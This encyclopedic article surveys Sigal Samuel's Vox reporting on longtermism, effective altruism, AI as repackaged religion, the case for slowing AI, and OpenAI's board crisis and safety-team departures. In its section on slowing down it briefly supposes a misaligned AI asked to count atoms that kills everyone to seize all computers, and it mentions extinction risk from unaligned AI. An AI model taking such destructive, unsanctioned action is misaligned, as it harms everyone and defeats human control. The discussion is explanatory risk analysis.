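# Sigal Samuel's reporting on OpenAI, AI safety and the debate over AI doom

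## From religion reporting to criticism of longtermism and of Silicon Valley's faith in AI

Sigal Samuel is a journalist and novelist from Montreal. She writes about artificial intelligence, neuroscience and ethics as a senior reporter at Future Perfect, a section of the American news site Vox, and co-hosts its podcast. Her articles on AI cover the philosophy behind the industry, the conduct of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and the dispute over whether advanced AI could wipe out humanity. She came to the subject from philosophy and religion, and that background shows in her questions about what the people building AI believe, where they got those beliefs, and who else has a say in the technology.

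### Career and Future Perfect

Samuel's father was a professor of Kabbalah, the Jewish mystical tradition, and taught it to her at the dining-room table. She went to an Orthodox Jewish day school and for a time planned to become a rabbi. She told Claire Schwartz in an interview for the magazine Guernica that her thinking changed at nineteen, while she was studying at a yeshiva in Israel. Her teachers had raised her to treat the words of the medieval philosopher Maimonides as practically God's own, but she realized that he was just a man. She still admired the texts as much, but now read them as the work of writers and editors with agendas. In her later articles, she treats the writings of technologists in much the same way.

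She has degrees in philosophy from McGill University and creative writing from the University of British Columbia. She was then an associate editor at the Daily Beast, opinion editor at the Jewish American news outlet the Forward, and religion editor at The Atlantic before moving to Vox. Her novel *The Mystics of Mile End*, about a Montreal family's entanglement with mysticism, won the Canadian Jewish Literary Award in 2016. Her children's book *Osnat and Her Dove* tells the story of the first female rabbi. According to Interfaith America's profile *Sigal Samuel*, her main subject at Vox is the future of consciousness, including both AI and neuroscience.

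Vox launched Future Perfect in 2018 under the influence of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and effort do the most good. The movement dates from the late 2000s, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022), and its central question is how people with means can have the greatest measurable impact. Future Perfect adopted that question as a guide to what to cover. The section relies partly on philanthropy, and in August 2022 it accepted a grant from the family foundation of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and one of effective altruism's largest donors. When Samuel criticised the movement that autumn, she was writing about her own section's inspiration and one of its funders, and she disclosed the grant in the article.

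### Terms and camps

Several terms recur throughout her work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that matches human problem-solving across many domains, and superintelligence means an AI smarter than any human and than humanity collectively. Alignment is the work of making an AI system act on the goals and values people intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

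People who worry about AI have tended to fall into two camps. The AI ethics camp prioritizes present harms, such as bias, surveillance and the concentration of power in a few companies, while the AI safety camp prioritizes catastrophic and existential risks from advanced AI. Effective altruists have supplied many of the safety camp's members and much of its money. Critics on the ethics side often suspect that talk of apocalypse serves the companies' interests. In July 2026, an essay in The Immanent Frame, a forum on religion and secularism, raised the possibility that the apocalyptic vision was only clickbait and marketing. Samuel does not fit neatly in either camp, because she shares the ethics camp's distrust of concentrated power but also takes the risk of extinction seriously.

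### The case against longtermism

Longtermism grew out of effective altruism in the decade before Samuel wrote about it. By 2022 it had a widely publicised book, *What We Owe the Future* by the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, which Elon Musk called a close match for his own philosophy. That year effective altruism's first political candidate ran for Congress in Oregon on a platform of preventing future disasters. He lost the Democratic primary, and MIT Technology Review reported that many voters found his priorities far-fetched even during a pandemic.

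In *Effective altruism's most controversial idea* (2022), Samuel complained that some of longtermism's fiercest critics were conflating different positions, though she thought the mistake forgivable because each position leads to the next. She compared the positions to three stations on a railway line. Weak longtermism holds that the long-term future matters more than people now recognize, and she thought most people who care about climate change already agree. Strong longtermism, which MacAskill developed with his colleague Hilary Greaves, makes the far future the most important consideration. "Galaxy-brain longtermism", her own label, adds that humanity should take big risks to make that future utopian. MacAskill's book mostly defends the weak version, though he told her he thought the strong one was probably right.

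The strong version of longtermism rests on arithmetic. If humanity lasts as long as the Earth stays habitable, at least a quadrillion people will come into existence, about 100,000 times the present population. Even if the chance of that is only 1 per cent, the expected number of future people is 10 trillion, more than a thousand for every person now alive. Anyone who counts all lives equally, regardless of when people live, will then care mainly about effects on the far future. In a 2019 paper, Greaves and MacAskill wrote that one could often ignore the effects of an action over its first 100 or even 1,000 years, except to break ties. MacAskill told Samuel that they dropped the passage from the 2021 version because they feared it would mislead the public. Samuel thought the passage accurately stated where the argument leads.

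The arithmetic uses expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the results, and choosing the action with the highest total. In an example Samuel took from a philosopher's critique, a donor can either save a million lives for certain or cut the probability of premature human extinction by 0.0001 per cent, which amounts to a one-in-a-million chance of saving at least 8 trillion lives. The gamble has an expected value of 8 million lives (8 trillion divided by a million), so it beats the certain rescue of 1 million, even though in 999,999 cases out of a million the donor saves nobody. The gamble would still break even at odds of one in eight million, and nobody knows how to estimate a probability that small.

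Philosophers call this the problem of fanaticism. Samuel compared using expected value for tiny chances of enormous payoffs to hunting a beluga whale with a butterfly net. She argued that the method works for a gambler in a casino but was never meant for such cases. MacAskill told her that he would not endorse longtermism if it depended on vanishingly small probabilities, but he denied that it does. He cited AI researchers who saw a 5 per cent chance that AI surpassing human intelligence would end in existential catastrophe, which would make death from AI more likely than death in a car crash.

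His reply works better for governments than for donors. The five per cent figure is the size of the danger, but a donor needs to know how much one donation would reduce it, and that reduction may again be tiny. A government deciding whether to fund safety research at all could plausibly change the total risk by a measurable amount.

Samuel's next objection was that nobody can foresee an action's consequences a thousand years from now. Longtermists concede this for many actions but recommend those whose good results might be locked in for a long time, such as setting international norms on nuclear weapons or rules for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Samuel accepted this answer but pointed out that strong longtermists who avoid betting on tiny probabilities, and who back only projects that look good on most versions of the future, are in practice close to weak longtermists. The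 two groups still differ on how much the present should give up, and MacAskill wrote on the last page of his book that he did not know how much that should be.

Longtermists have more trouble with the objection from justice, which is that people in poverty need help now and that moving money away from them harms them, if only by omission. MacAskill accepts that some moral rules limit the pursuit of good outcomes, but he does not think that redirecting funds breaks any of them. Samuel replied that anyone who regards health care or housing as a basic right could reasonably disagree. Greaves admitted to her that she felt awful whenever she walked past a homeless person, and that committing fully to her own philosophy was like standing on a pin over a chasm. She still held to it, because future people are more numerous and have fewer advocates. In 2022, as Samuel acknowledged, effective altruists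 still spent far more on global health than on AI safety, so the worry was mostly about where the money was heading.

The case for the galaxy-brain version of longtermism depends on population ethics. On what philosophers call the total view, a world with more good lives in it is better. MacAskill holds this view and draws from it a moral case for settling space. Samuel considers it a category error, because she thinks well-being matters only to beings who already exist to feel it. She was more concerned about a practical danger, that a prize of cosmic size can justify almost anything. MacAskill himself described technologists who see a 5 per cent chance of dying in an AGI catastrophe and a 10 per cent chance of utopia, and who rush ahead. He did not want such people building AGI. But when Samuel asked whether non-philosophers would grasp the difference between a very important future and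 one that overrides every other duty, he conceded that the distinction might be too subtle.

Samuel instead wanted funding to be divided among moral outlooks, and a wider group of people to decide how. She took the first idea from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who proposed dividing a budget among rival outlooks according to how plausible each seems. Outlooks would get a bonus for unusually good opportunities and another for claiming higher stakes, but longtermism could not win automatically because of the number of future people it counts. Samuel asked who would decide how plausible each outlook is. She sided with Carla Cremer, an Oxford scholar who wanted the field to fund its critics and give up central control of grants, and she suggested citizens' assemblies as a model. A longtermist could answer that future people cannot attend an assembly, and that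 longtermists' original complaint was that future people are absent from politics.

Cotra also told Samuel that she worked on AI risk, but not for longtermist reasons. She thought AGI might arrive as early as 2040 and carry a real risk of extinction, which made it a danger to people already alive. Someone can therefore reject the longtermist argument about quadrillions of future lives and still have reason to worry about AI.

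### After Bankman-Fried

In November 2022 Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed. He had secretly transferred customers' money to a hedge fund he also owned and lost at least $1 billion of it, as Samuel's colleague Dylan Matthews recounted in Vox's *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022). In an article that month, quoted in Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022), Samuel described a lunch during Bankman-Fried's student days. He wanted to work on animal welfare, but MacAskill persuaded him to make a fortune and give it away. Effective altruists call this strategy earning to give.

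MacAskill responded to the scandal publicly in *A personal statement on FTX* (2022). He wrote that Bankman-Fried, if he had committed fraud, had abandoned the movement's principles, because a clear-thinking effective altruist should strongly oppose the idea that ends justify means. MacAskill also admitted that he had probably been wrong to think such misuse of these ideas unlikely. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

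How much the philosophy contributed is hard to determine. Bankman-Fried told Kelsey Piper, another Vox reporter, that his talk of ethics had been mostly a front, which would seem to clear effective altruism of blame. But the philosopher Eden Lin, commenting at Daily Nous, thought the front was Bankman-Fried's earlier assurance that one should not do wrong for the greater good. If Lin is right, Bankman-Fried may have been the kind of sincere believer who worried Samuel.

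An interview he gave the economist Tyler Cowen that March, before the collapse, provides better evidence. Cowen offered him a game with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the Earth and a 49 per cent chance of losing everything, and asked if he would keep playing. He said yes, with a small caveat. Each round multiplies the expected value by 1.02, so someone who strictly maximises expected value would never stop. After ten rounds the expected value has risen by about 22 per cent, but the chance that anything survives is about 0.12 per cent. The interview shows that at least one rich person held the view Samuel describes as the third station. It doesn't prove that a theory caused a fraud, and many utilitarians reject such bets.

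The collapse affected Samuel's own desk when Vox paused the project that Bankman-Fried's foundation had funded. Vox disclosed this in the notes to its podcast episode *Can effective altruism be redeemed?*, in which Samuel asked Holden Karnofsky, the head of Open Philanthropy, what the movement should reform.

### "Religion, repackaged"

Less than a year later, Samuel returned to the all-or-nothing wager and traced it further back in *Silicon Valley's vision for AI?*, published by Vox on 7 September 2023. She opened by describing what technologists expect from AI in the language of a sermon, promising the reader a kind of paradise within ten years, with no sickness or death, perfect knowledge and a home in the heavens. She argued that much of the excitement about superintelligence recycles religious ideas, and that most of the secular people who hold these ideas do not know it.

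She drew three main parallels. Technologists hope to upload their minds to computers and live on digitally, which corresponds to eternal life. They describe AI as an agent that can determine with mathematical certainty what is best, much like an all-knowing judge. They expect AGI to bring salvation if it goes well and doom if it goes badly. She cited Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had written that much of the enthusiasm for AGI seemed to him to be "misplaced religious impulses from people brought up in a secular culture". She also found religious features in effective altruism, such as prophet-like leaders, canonical texts, rituals and tithing.

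Samuel argued that these ideas have a historical line of descent. Medieval Catholicism encouraged technology, and the Church helped spread mills, metallurgy and clocks. The historian David Noble had made a similar argument. *Theology and Technology*, in the St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology, summarises his view that Benedictine monks gave manual work a spiritual dignity and that the ninth-century thinker Erigena raised the mechanical arts higher still. Samuel traced the line on to Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a twentieth-century French Jesuit who believed that evolution, aided by technology, would merge humans and machines in an explosion of intelligence, the "omega point", and so bring about the kingdom of God. The inventor Ray Kurzweil came close to this idea in 1999, when he wrote that humanity and its computers would change the nature of mortality.

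Samuel summarized the creed in three propositions: life as we know it may end soon; we therefore need to bet on something that can save us; and because the stakes are so high, we should go all in. In this simple form, the last step is a poor inference. High stakes are a reason to compare the odds of every available bet, including waiting, and Samuel had already argued that year for slowing AI down. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist who studies military AI at Queen Mary University of London, told her why people might skip that comparison: "if something is sacred it's worth doing the worst things for."

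### What the resemblance proves

A belief can have religious origins and still be true. In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, the historian Thomas Moynihan conceded more to the religious reading than most defenders of AI safety would. He noted that late medieval theologians imagined God as an agent of unlimited power, bound by no human standard, and distinguished what God does from the far wider range of what God could do. Researchers now distinguish aligned from unaligned superintelligence in a similar way. Moynihan, a visiting researcher at a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, still held that the risks are real.

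Moynihan's argument draws on an older debate about progress. In 1949 Karl Löwith claimed that the modern idea of progress was only a secular form of Christian hope, and therefore illegitimate. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that progress was a new idea that filled the gap Christianity left when the promised end of the world did not come. In his view the idea was sound, but people then expected more of it than it could deliver. Moynihan thinks something similar happens with AI. He also distinguishes extinction, which leaves nobody in the universe to care, from apocalypse, which completes the universe's moral order. This distinction weakens Samuel's pairing of salvation with doom, because the doom that safety researchers fear involves no judgment or reward.

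The label is also easy to apply. Opponents of the climate movement call its scientists fanatics, but that doesn't change the physics of carbon dioxide. The philosopher Émile Torres goes further than Samuel and treats those who fear AI and those who want to speed it up as rival sects of one faith, a grouping that critics find too broad, according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026). If both groups do share a religion, calling it one doesn't show which group is right.

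In *Searching for God in Silicon Valley*, Balwit (2026), chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, writes that nobody she has met means the local joke about "building God" literally. This doesn't address Samuel's claim, which was that people absorb religious ideas without noticing. Her claim is hard to refute, though, because a technologist who admits to religious impulses confirms it, and a denial can be dismissed as a failure to notice them. Christianity Today's *AI's Hopes and Dreams are Christianity Repackaged* offered Samuel's essay to preachers as sermon material. Mind Matters' *AI as Refashioned Religion* found her case compelling but quoted the writer Wesley J. Smith on a basic difference: Christians receive eternal life from a loving God, while transhumanists, who want to use technology to remake the human species, intend to achieve it themselves.

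The resemblance helps show where people are likely to reason badly. Someone who has inherited a hope for a final, perfect state of the world will demand too little evidence that AGI can deliver one, or that it will come soon, and may accept present harms for its sake. Eugenics is a grim precedent. Francis Galton, who coined the word, wrote in 1904 that it should become a religious tenet of the future, and The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026) connects the promoters of AI to eugenics through this ambition to give science the authority of religion. Eugenics was wrong because its science was bad and it was cruel, and its quasi-religious standing helps explain why so many educated people failed to see either fault.

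Samuel has since found people who hold the faith openly. For Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), she attended a symposium in New York whose organiser wants humanity to build an AI worthy of succeeding it. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there. A researcher from one of the major AI companies told her that human extinction would be acceptable "on the cosmic level", since the human spirit would live on in the text that trained the machines. She also quoted Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to accelerate AI and calls the movement a "meta-religion". This is much closer to what Schwarz warned of than anything in the 2023 essay, because here the sacred goal explicitly outranks human survival.

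Samuel calls people who say that a more valuable species should take our place "successionists." She asks to whom that species would be more valuable, arguing that value is always value to someone and that there is no cosmic vantage point from which to hand the world over. Her argument does not depend on where the successionists' ideas came from.

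## The case for slowing down AI, and the movement to pause it

In *The case for slowing down AI* (2023), which Vox published in March around the launch of OpenAI's GPT-4 model, Samuel proposed that companies and governments deliberately slow the technology. This was an alternative to the all-or-nothing wager that she would describe as religious six months later. She wrote that people cannot uninvent the nuclear bomb, but she took hope from the fact that nobody had yet built a catastrophic AI and people could still decide not to.

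### What should slow down, and how

Samuel wanted to slow the work that makes AI systems more powerful, so that people had time to get used to the systems they already had. She was worried about misalignment. In her example, people ask a very capable system to count the atoms in the universe, and it kills everyone so that it can use all the world's computers for the calculation. She saw the same fault on a small scale in an Amazon hiring algorithm, which learned from the company's past choices to reject women. So readers who find extinction far-fetched can still accept much of her argument.

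Ajeya Cotra told Samuel that she would have laboratories stop making AI more powerful for five to ten years, while researchers did as much safety work on existing systems as was still useful. The laboratories would then build slightly more powerful systems and wait another five to ten years. Cotra did not expect any of this to happen.

Cotra also compared three routes to an AI that could automate the work behind science and economic growth, assuming it was 20 years away. AI might leap ahead in the next two years, laboratories might pause for 18 years before a leap in the last two, or AI might improve gradually over the whole period. She thought gradual improvement was best. She worried that computing power would keep growing during a long pause, and that AI might then advance even faster than in 2023.

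Cotra likened the gradual route to flattening the curve in the Covid-19 pandemic, when quarantines spread infections over time so that hospitals could cope. The analogy shows why speed matters even if the end result is the same. It is less helpful for understanding what a delay achieves, because slowing an epidemic helps even if hospitals change nothing, while slowing AI development helps mainly if legislators and safety researchers use the extra years. Samuel wrote more about how to gain that time than about how to use it.

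Most of Samuel's proposals were meant to change incentives. She took two ideas from a paper by Anthropic staff: giving academics more resources, since they have less reason to rush out products, and turning voluntary good practice into law. She thought public shaming of reckless work could also move companies that care about their reputations. She also suggested that journals could verify a result without publishing details that would help other laboratories go faster. Not all of these measures would slow AI. Academics with cheap computing power might advance its capabilities too, and secrecy would make companies' claims harder to check. Samuel did not propose a limit on how powerful a system anyone could train, although Cotra's plan would need one.

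### Three objections

Technologists often told Samuel that if they did not build the technology, someone else would. She replied with examples of technologies that people have restrained. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s. Geneticists paused early work on recombinant DNA and then agreed on rules for it. Hardly anyone pursues human cloning, even though no treaty coordinates that restraint. These cases show that people can delay valuable technologies. They are weaker evidence that people can slow AI, because medicine has ethics boards and a tradition of caution, which Samuel conceded the technology industry lacks.

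One of her precedents for restraint also provides evidence against her case, because rivalry ended the restraint. In the late 1930s the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded some colleagues to keep their work on nuclear fission secret. Then, fearing a German bomb, he wrote with Albert Einstein to President Roosevelt to urge an American nuclear programme.

Samuel's second objection was about the same kind of rivalry, with China in Germany's place. A senior Microsoft executive told her that the US could not risk slowing down, because he did not believe for a moment that Chinese institutions would do the same. Samuel answered by citing Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who compared AI to electricity and said that how countries use it matters more than who gets it first. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding added that China might choose to go slower, since its government wants technology it can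 control. The comparison with electricity works for most uses of AI, but it fails if AI can speed up AI research, because a small lead could then grow quickly.

The remaining objection was that researchers need advanced AI to learn how to make it safe, just as nobody in the age of the horse and cart could have written good rules for cars. Samuel quoted Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI and thought people of that age might still have come up with seat belts and an agreed side of the road. Samuel also pointed out that the systems of 2023 were already advanced and that even their makers could not explain them. This was her most convincing reply, since there was plenty left to study. But it supports a pause only while researchers can still learn from existing systems. After that, Cotra's plan would let laboratories move on.

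### Grace's argument and the logic of a race

Samuel took many of these replies from Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) had made the case three months earlier to a narrower audience, the AI safety community. She complained that people who would try to design a perfectly good, godlike machine dismissed coordination between humans as too ambitious. Grace was also more tentative than Samuel. She had no strong view on whether any particular measure was wise, but thought the first guess should be "probably".

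Her main contribution was to ask whether AI is an arms race. She compared simple games in which two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds loses one unit, and one who builds alone also takes the rival's ten units. In the more dangerous versions, building by either player may destroy everything, in which case both lose ten units. The table shows one player's payoffs.

| Game | Both hold back | You alone build | Rival alone builds | Both build |
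|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary arms race | 0 | +9 | −10 | −1 |
| Building always destroys everything | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |
| Building has a 50 per cent chance of destroying everything | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |

In the ordinary race, building is the better choice whatever the rival does. If destruction is certain, building is always the worse choice. If the chance of destruction is 50 percent, the best move is to copy the rival.

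Grace made these numbers up, and she noted that extinction would be more than ten times as costly as the research. A higher figure strengthens her case considerably. If destruction is more than 17 times as bad as losing the race, even a 5 per cent chance of it makes holding back the better choice, provided the rival also holds back. But the Microsoft executive was asking the right question, because holding back does not prevent destruction if the rival will build regardless. In that case, joining in remains the better choice until the chance of destruction reaches 90 per cent, however terrible the destruction would be.

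Grace also answered that with another model, in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed, and half of one side's safety work also benefits the other. She assumed that an unaligned AI had a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and that the rival cared only about speed. The best choice was still to put everything into safety, even though this cut the chance of winning from 50 per cent to zero. That result depends on the rival adopting the safety work. Grace acknowledged that the models were crude and that the answer changes with the assumptions.

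Critics can accept that a slowdown is possible and still oppose it because of who would slow down. Grace summarized the blogger Scott Alexander's argument that a campaign by worried people would mostly slow American laboratories, and the most careful of those, leaving the future to the reckless. Delay also leads to deaths if AI would cure diseases. Samuel's strep A example shows how serious this harm can be, since the infection was killing 500,000 people a year while the ban on trials lasted. The best response to Alexander is to have rules that bind everyone, which Samuel discussed next.

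### A commons instead of a race

In July 2023 she described the problem differently in *AI is a "tragedy of the commons"* (2023). A commons is a shared resource, such as a pasture or the atmosphere, that each user has reason to overuse. Here the resource is society's capacity to absorb the effects of AI. Each company can argue that holding back would be pointless because a rival would go ahead anyway, and if they all reason this way, everyone suffers.

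She preferred this picture because people have solved such problems. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel prize in 2009, found communities from Switzerland to the Philippines that managed shared resources well, and drew eight principles from them. Samuel matched some of these principles to existing proposals for AI. Tracking the chips used to train large models would be a form of monitoring, legal liability could penalize rule-breakers, and agreements between countries would add rules at a higher level.

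The commons analogy fits AI only partly, because nobody can measure how much AI a society can absorb the way villagers can see that a pasture is bare. Voluntary restraint is also easy to exploit. Clemson News' *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem* explained that companies that carry on while others pause get ahead and later share the benefits of the safer methods. Ostrom's principles include sanctions for this reason, so the analogy favours regulation over good intentions. The small number of leading AI companies at least makes monitoring easier.

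### Consent and the polls

One of Ostrom's principles is that everyone affected by the rules should help write them. Samuel argued for this herself in two more articles that year. In *What normal Americans, not AI companies, want for AI* (2023), she quoted Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of the industry, who said the evidence showed that self-regulation does not work. Samuel added that unelected technology executives were seeking enormous power.

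Samuel went further in *AI that's smarter than humans?* (2023), which Mind Matters' *New Poll Says Most People Don't Want "Super AI"* (2023) quoted at length. Executives such as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief, readily said AGI might cause mass unemployment and change the entire world order. Samuel argued that, by their own account, they were making a political decision for everyone without the public's agreement. According to a summary by Best of AI, she reported that 63 per cent of American voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence.

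Both articles relied on polling. In July 2023 YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a new think tank. According to the institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, 72 per cent preferred slowing down AI development and 8 per cent preferred speeding it up, while 82 per cent did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. The 63 per cent figure appears to come from the institute's September survey of 1,118 voters, which had a margin of error of 3.2 points. The institute was founded to advocate for oversight of AI, so it was not a neutral sponsor. Its launch announcement said that politicians had an incentive to support a slowdown because voters did.

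Other surveys found similar but weaker support for caution. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reported that in 2023, 49 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 30 per cent thought the pace was fine and 2.5 per cent thought it was too slow. In a Rethink Priorities survey that first showed people arguments on both sides, 51 per cent supported a pause on AI research and 25 per cent opposed it, according to AI Impacts' collection of polls. The margin varied with the wording of the question, but in all of these surveys more people wanted greater caution than wanted less.

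More recent polls are mixed. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found that three-quarters of 2,000 American adults wanted strong regulation, though the institute campaigns on AI risk. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 per cent said it was extremely or very important for the US to lead the world in AI. Some people probably want both caution and US leadership, and can say so in a poll without choosing between them.

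Polls can show that the public has not consented, which is enough for this part of Samuel's argument. They cannot show what people would decide after a real debate, and American voters cannot consent for everyone else. The argument is also about who decides, so it would support going faster if a well-informed public voted for that. One objection is that people rarely vote on new technologies before companies release them. Samuel can reply that few inventors predict that their product may upend the economy or kill everyone.

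### Protesters

Activists have protested outside AI companies' offices to demand a pause. Pause AI campaigns within the law. Guido Reichstadter and another former member founded the rival group Stop AI in 2024 after a split over civil disobedience, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), and Reichstadter later went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. Another group, Stop the AI Race, marched on the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. According to Futurism, Michaël Trazzi, one of the group's organisers, told reporters that AI able to automate AI research and improve itself could cause human extinction, and claimed the march was the largest AI safety protest in American history. Such protests use the kind of stigma that Samuel had urged readers not to underestimate.

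### Pacing the frontier in 2026

When Samuel wrote her essay, slowing AI down was close to taboo in the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

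Altman's position had changed strikingly since 2023, when he argued that people in liberal democracies should want OpenAI, rather than authoritarian governments, to succeed. He now told reporters that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI, and that pacing it was in everyone's interest. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories still acknowledged that no laboratory could realistically slow down alone. They no longer claimed that progress was inevitable, but they still worried about rivals.

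Anthropic then slowed down a little on its own. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work.

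Amodei called six weeks very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and it would use up half of a three-month lead. But a pause can set one company back considerably and still barely slow the field, because its rivals keep going. Six weeks is also about a fortieth of the shortest pause Cotra had wanted, and she wanted it everywhere. The delay is evidence that a leading company can choose to wait, but it did very little to slow AI progress overall.

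In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), state legislators had already called on the laboratories to negotiate a common pacing framework that third parties could verify. They said it should not replace government action. Such a framework could meet the objection about rivals if enough of them joined.

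## OpenAI's safety departures, its restructuring, and whether an AI company can be ethical

No American law in 2024 required AI companies to slow down, so much depended on whether they would restrain themselves. OpenAI had built more restraint into its structure than most. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and in 2019 it created a for-profit arm to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled that arm, and investors could earn at most a fixed multiple of what they put in.

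### The board that tried to fire Altman

Sam Altman presented the board's power over him as a safeguard, telling Bloomberg in June 2023, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* recalled the interview a few months later, after the directors had tried to oust him. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, the board consisted of Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, including the safety researcher Helen Toner. On 17 November 2023 it removed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

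The vast majority of employees threatened to quit, many of them for jobs at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about existential risk, concluded, "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad."

It is less clear whether the dispute was about safety. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reported that an executive told staff Altman's firing had nothing to do with the company's safety practices, and that Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, also denied that a specific disagreement on safety was behind it. Mowshowitz recounts from Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's 2026 New Yorker article that Sutskever had collected about seventy pages of Slack messages to show why Altman and Brockman should not run the company. On a call after the firing,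 directors pressed Altman to admit a pattern of deception, and people on the call remember him replying, "I can't change my personality."

A law firm that OpenAI hired found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The investigation never produced a written report, according to Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker's findings. On this evidence, the directors' complaint was mainly about honesty. Honesty matters for safety because part-time directors know little about a laboratory's work except what its chief executive tells them.

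### "I lost trust"

In *I lost trust*, which Vox published on 17 May 2024, Samuel tried to explain why OpenAI's long-term safety staff were leaving. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team, had announced their departures that Tuesday. OpenAI had formed the team in 2023 to work out how to align superintelligent AI. At least five other safety-minded employees had left since November 2023. Cullen O'Keefe, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders had resigned, and OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks.

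People on social media asked "What did Ilya see?", speculating that Sutskever had left because of a terrifying secret breakthrough. Samuel thought the explanation was more ordinary. Her sources said that safety-minded staff had lost faith in Altman, and one described trust collapsing "like dominoes falling one by one". They accused him of manipulation and of saying one thing about safety while doing another. She also pointed to his efforts to raise money from autocratic governments, including Saudi Arabia's, for a new chip-making venture. More chips would speed up the technology, which seemed inconsistent with his stated aim of building it as safely as possible.

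Only one of the former employees explained his reasons to her on the record. Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting, said he had joined hoping that OpenAI would behave more responsibly as it came closer to AGI. He "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI", and quit. This supports her account of why people left, but he criticized the leadership in general rather than Altman specifically. The case against Altman came from people she did not name, so readers in May 2024 had to rely largely on her word. The New Yorker's later reporting on Sutskever's complaints makes the case against Altman more credible.

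Leike explained his departure on the day her article appeared, writing that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He too avoided naming Altman, an omission that Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Exodus* called conspicuous. His complaints were about resources and priorities, which fits Samuel's explanation, and he mentioned no frightening discovery.

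The complaint about computing power is the easiest to check. In July 2023 OpenAI promised the superalignment team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. OpenAI was growing so fast that this amount might be a small share of its capacity by 2027. A slow first year would not by itself have broken the four-year promise. But a member of the team told TechCrunch that OpenAI often refused requests for even a fraction of the promised amount, and the New Yorker later put the team's actual share at around 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after less than a year, and moved its remaining members to other research groups.

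Altman first replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". In a longer statement, he and Brockman cited the company's early calls for international governance, its safety work on GPT-4, and its Preparedness Framework, a policy for assessing dangerous capabilities. They said they would accept delaying a system's release if it had not met their safety standard. They did not address the missing computing power, and Mowshowitz found nothing new in the statement.

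The Decoder suggested other possible explanations for the departures. Competition might have pushed OpenAI to hurry, or its managers might have come to think AGI was further off. It also took the staff's revolt in November as a sign that distrust of Altman was not widespread. That is weak evidence, because many employees held a financial stake in the company, which investors valued at up to $90 billion, and would have lost a lot of money if it collapsed. Some researchers outside OpenAI thought superalignment was the wrong approach and were glad to see the resources go elsewhere. Their view might justify closing one team, but it doesn't explain why so many people working on long-term risk left. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of them had gone by August.

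### The exit agreements and the right to warn

Samuel wrote that few former employees would speak openly, partly because OpenAI had them sign agreements not to criticise it. In another Vox story the same day, her colleague Kelsey Piper revealed how those agreements worked.

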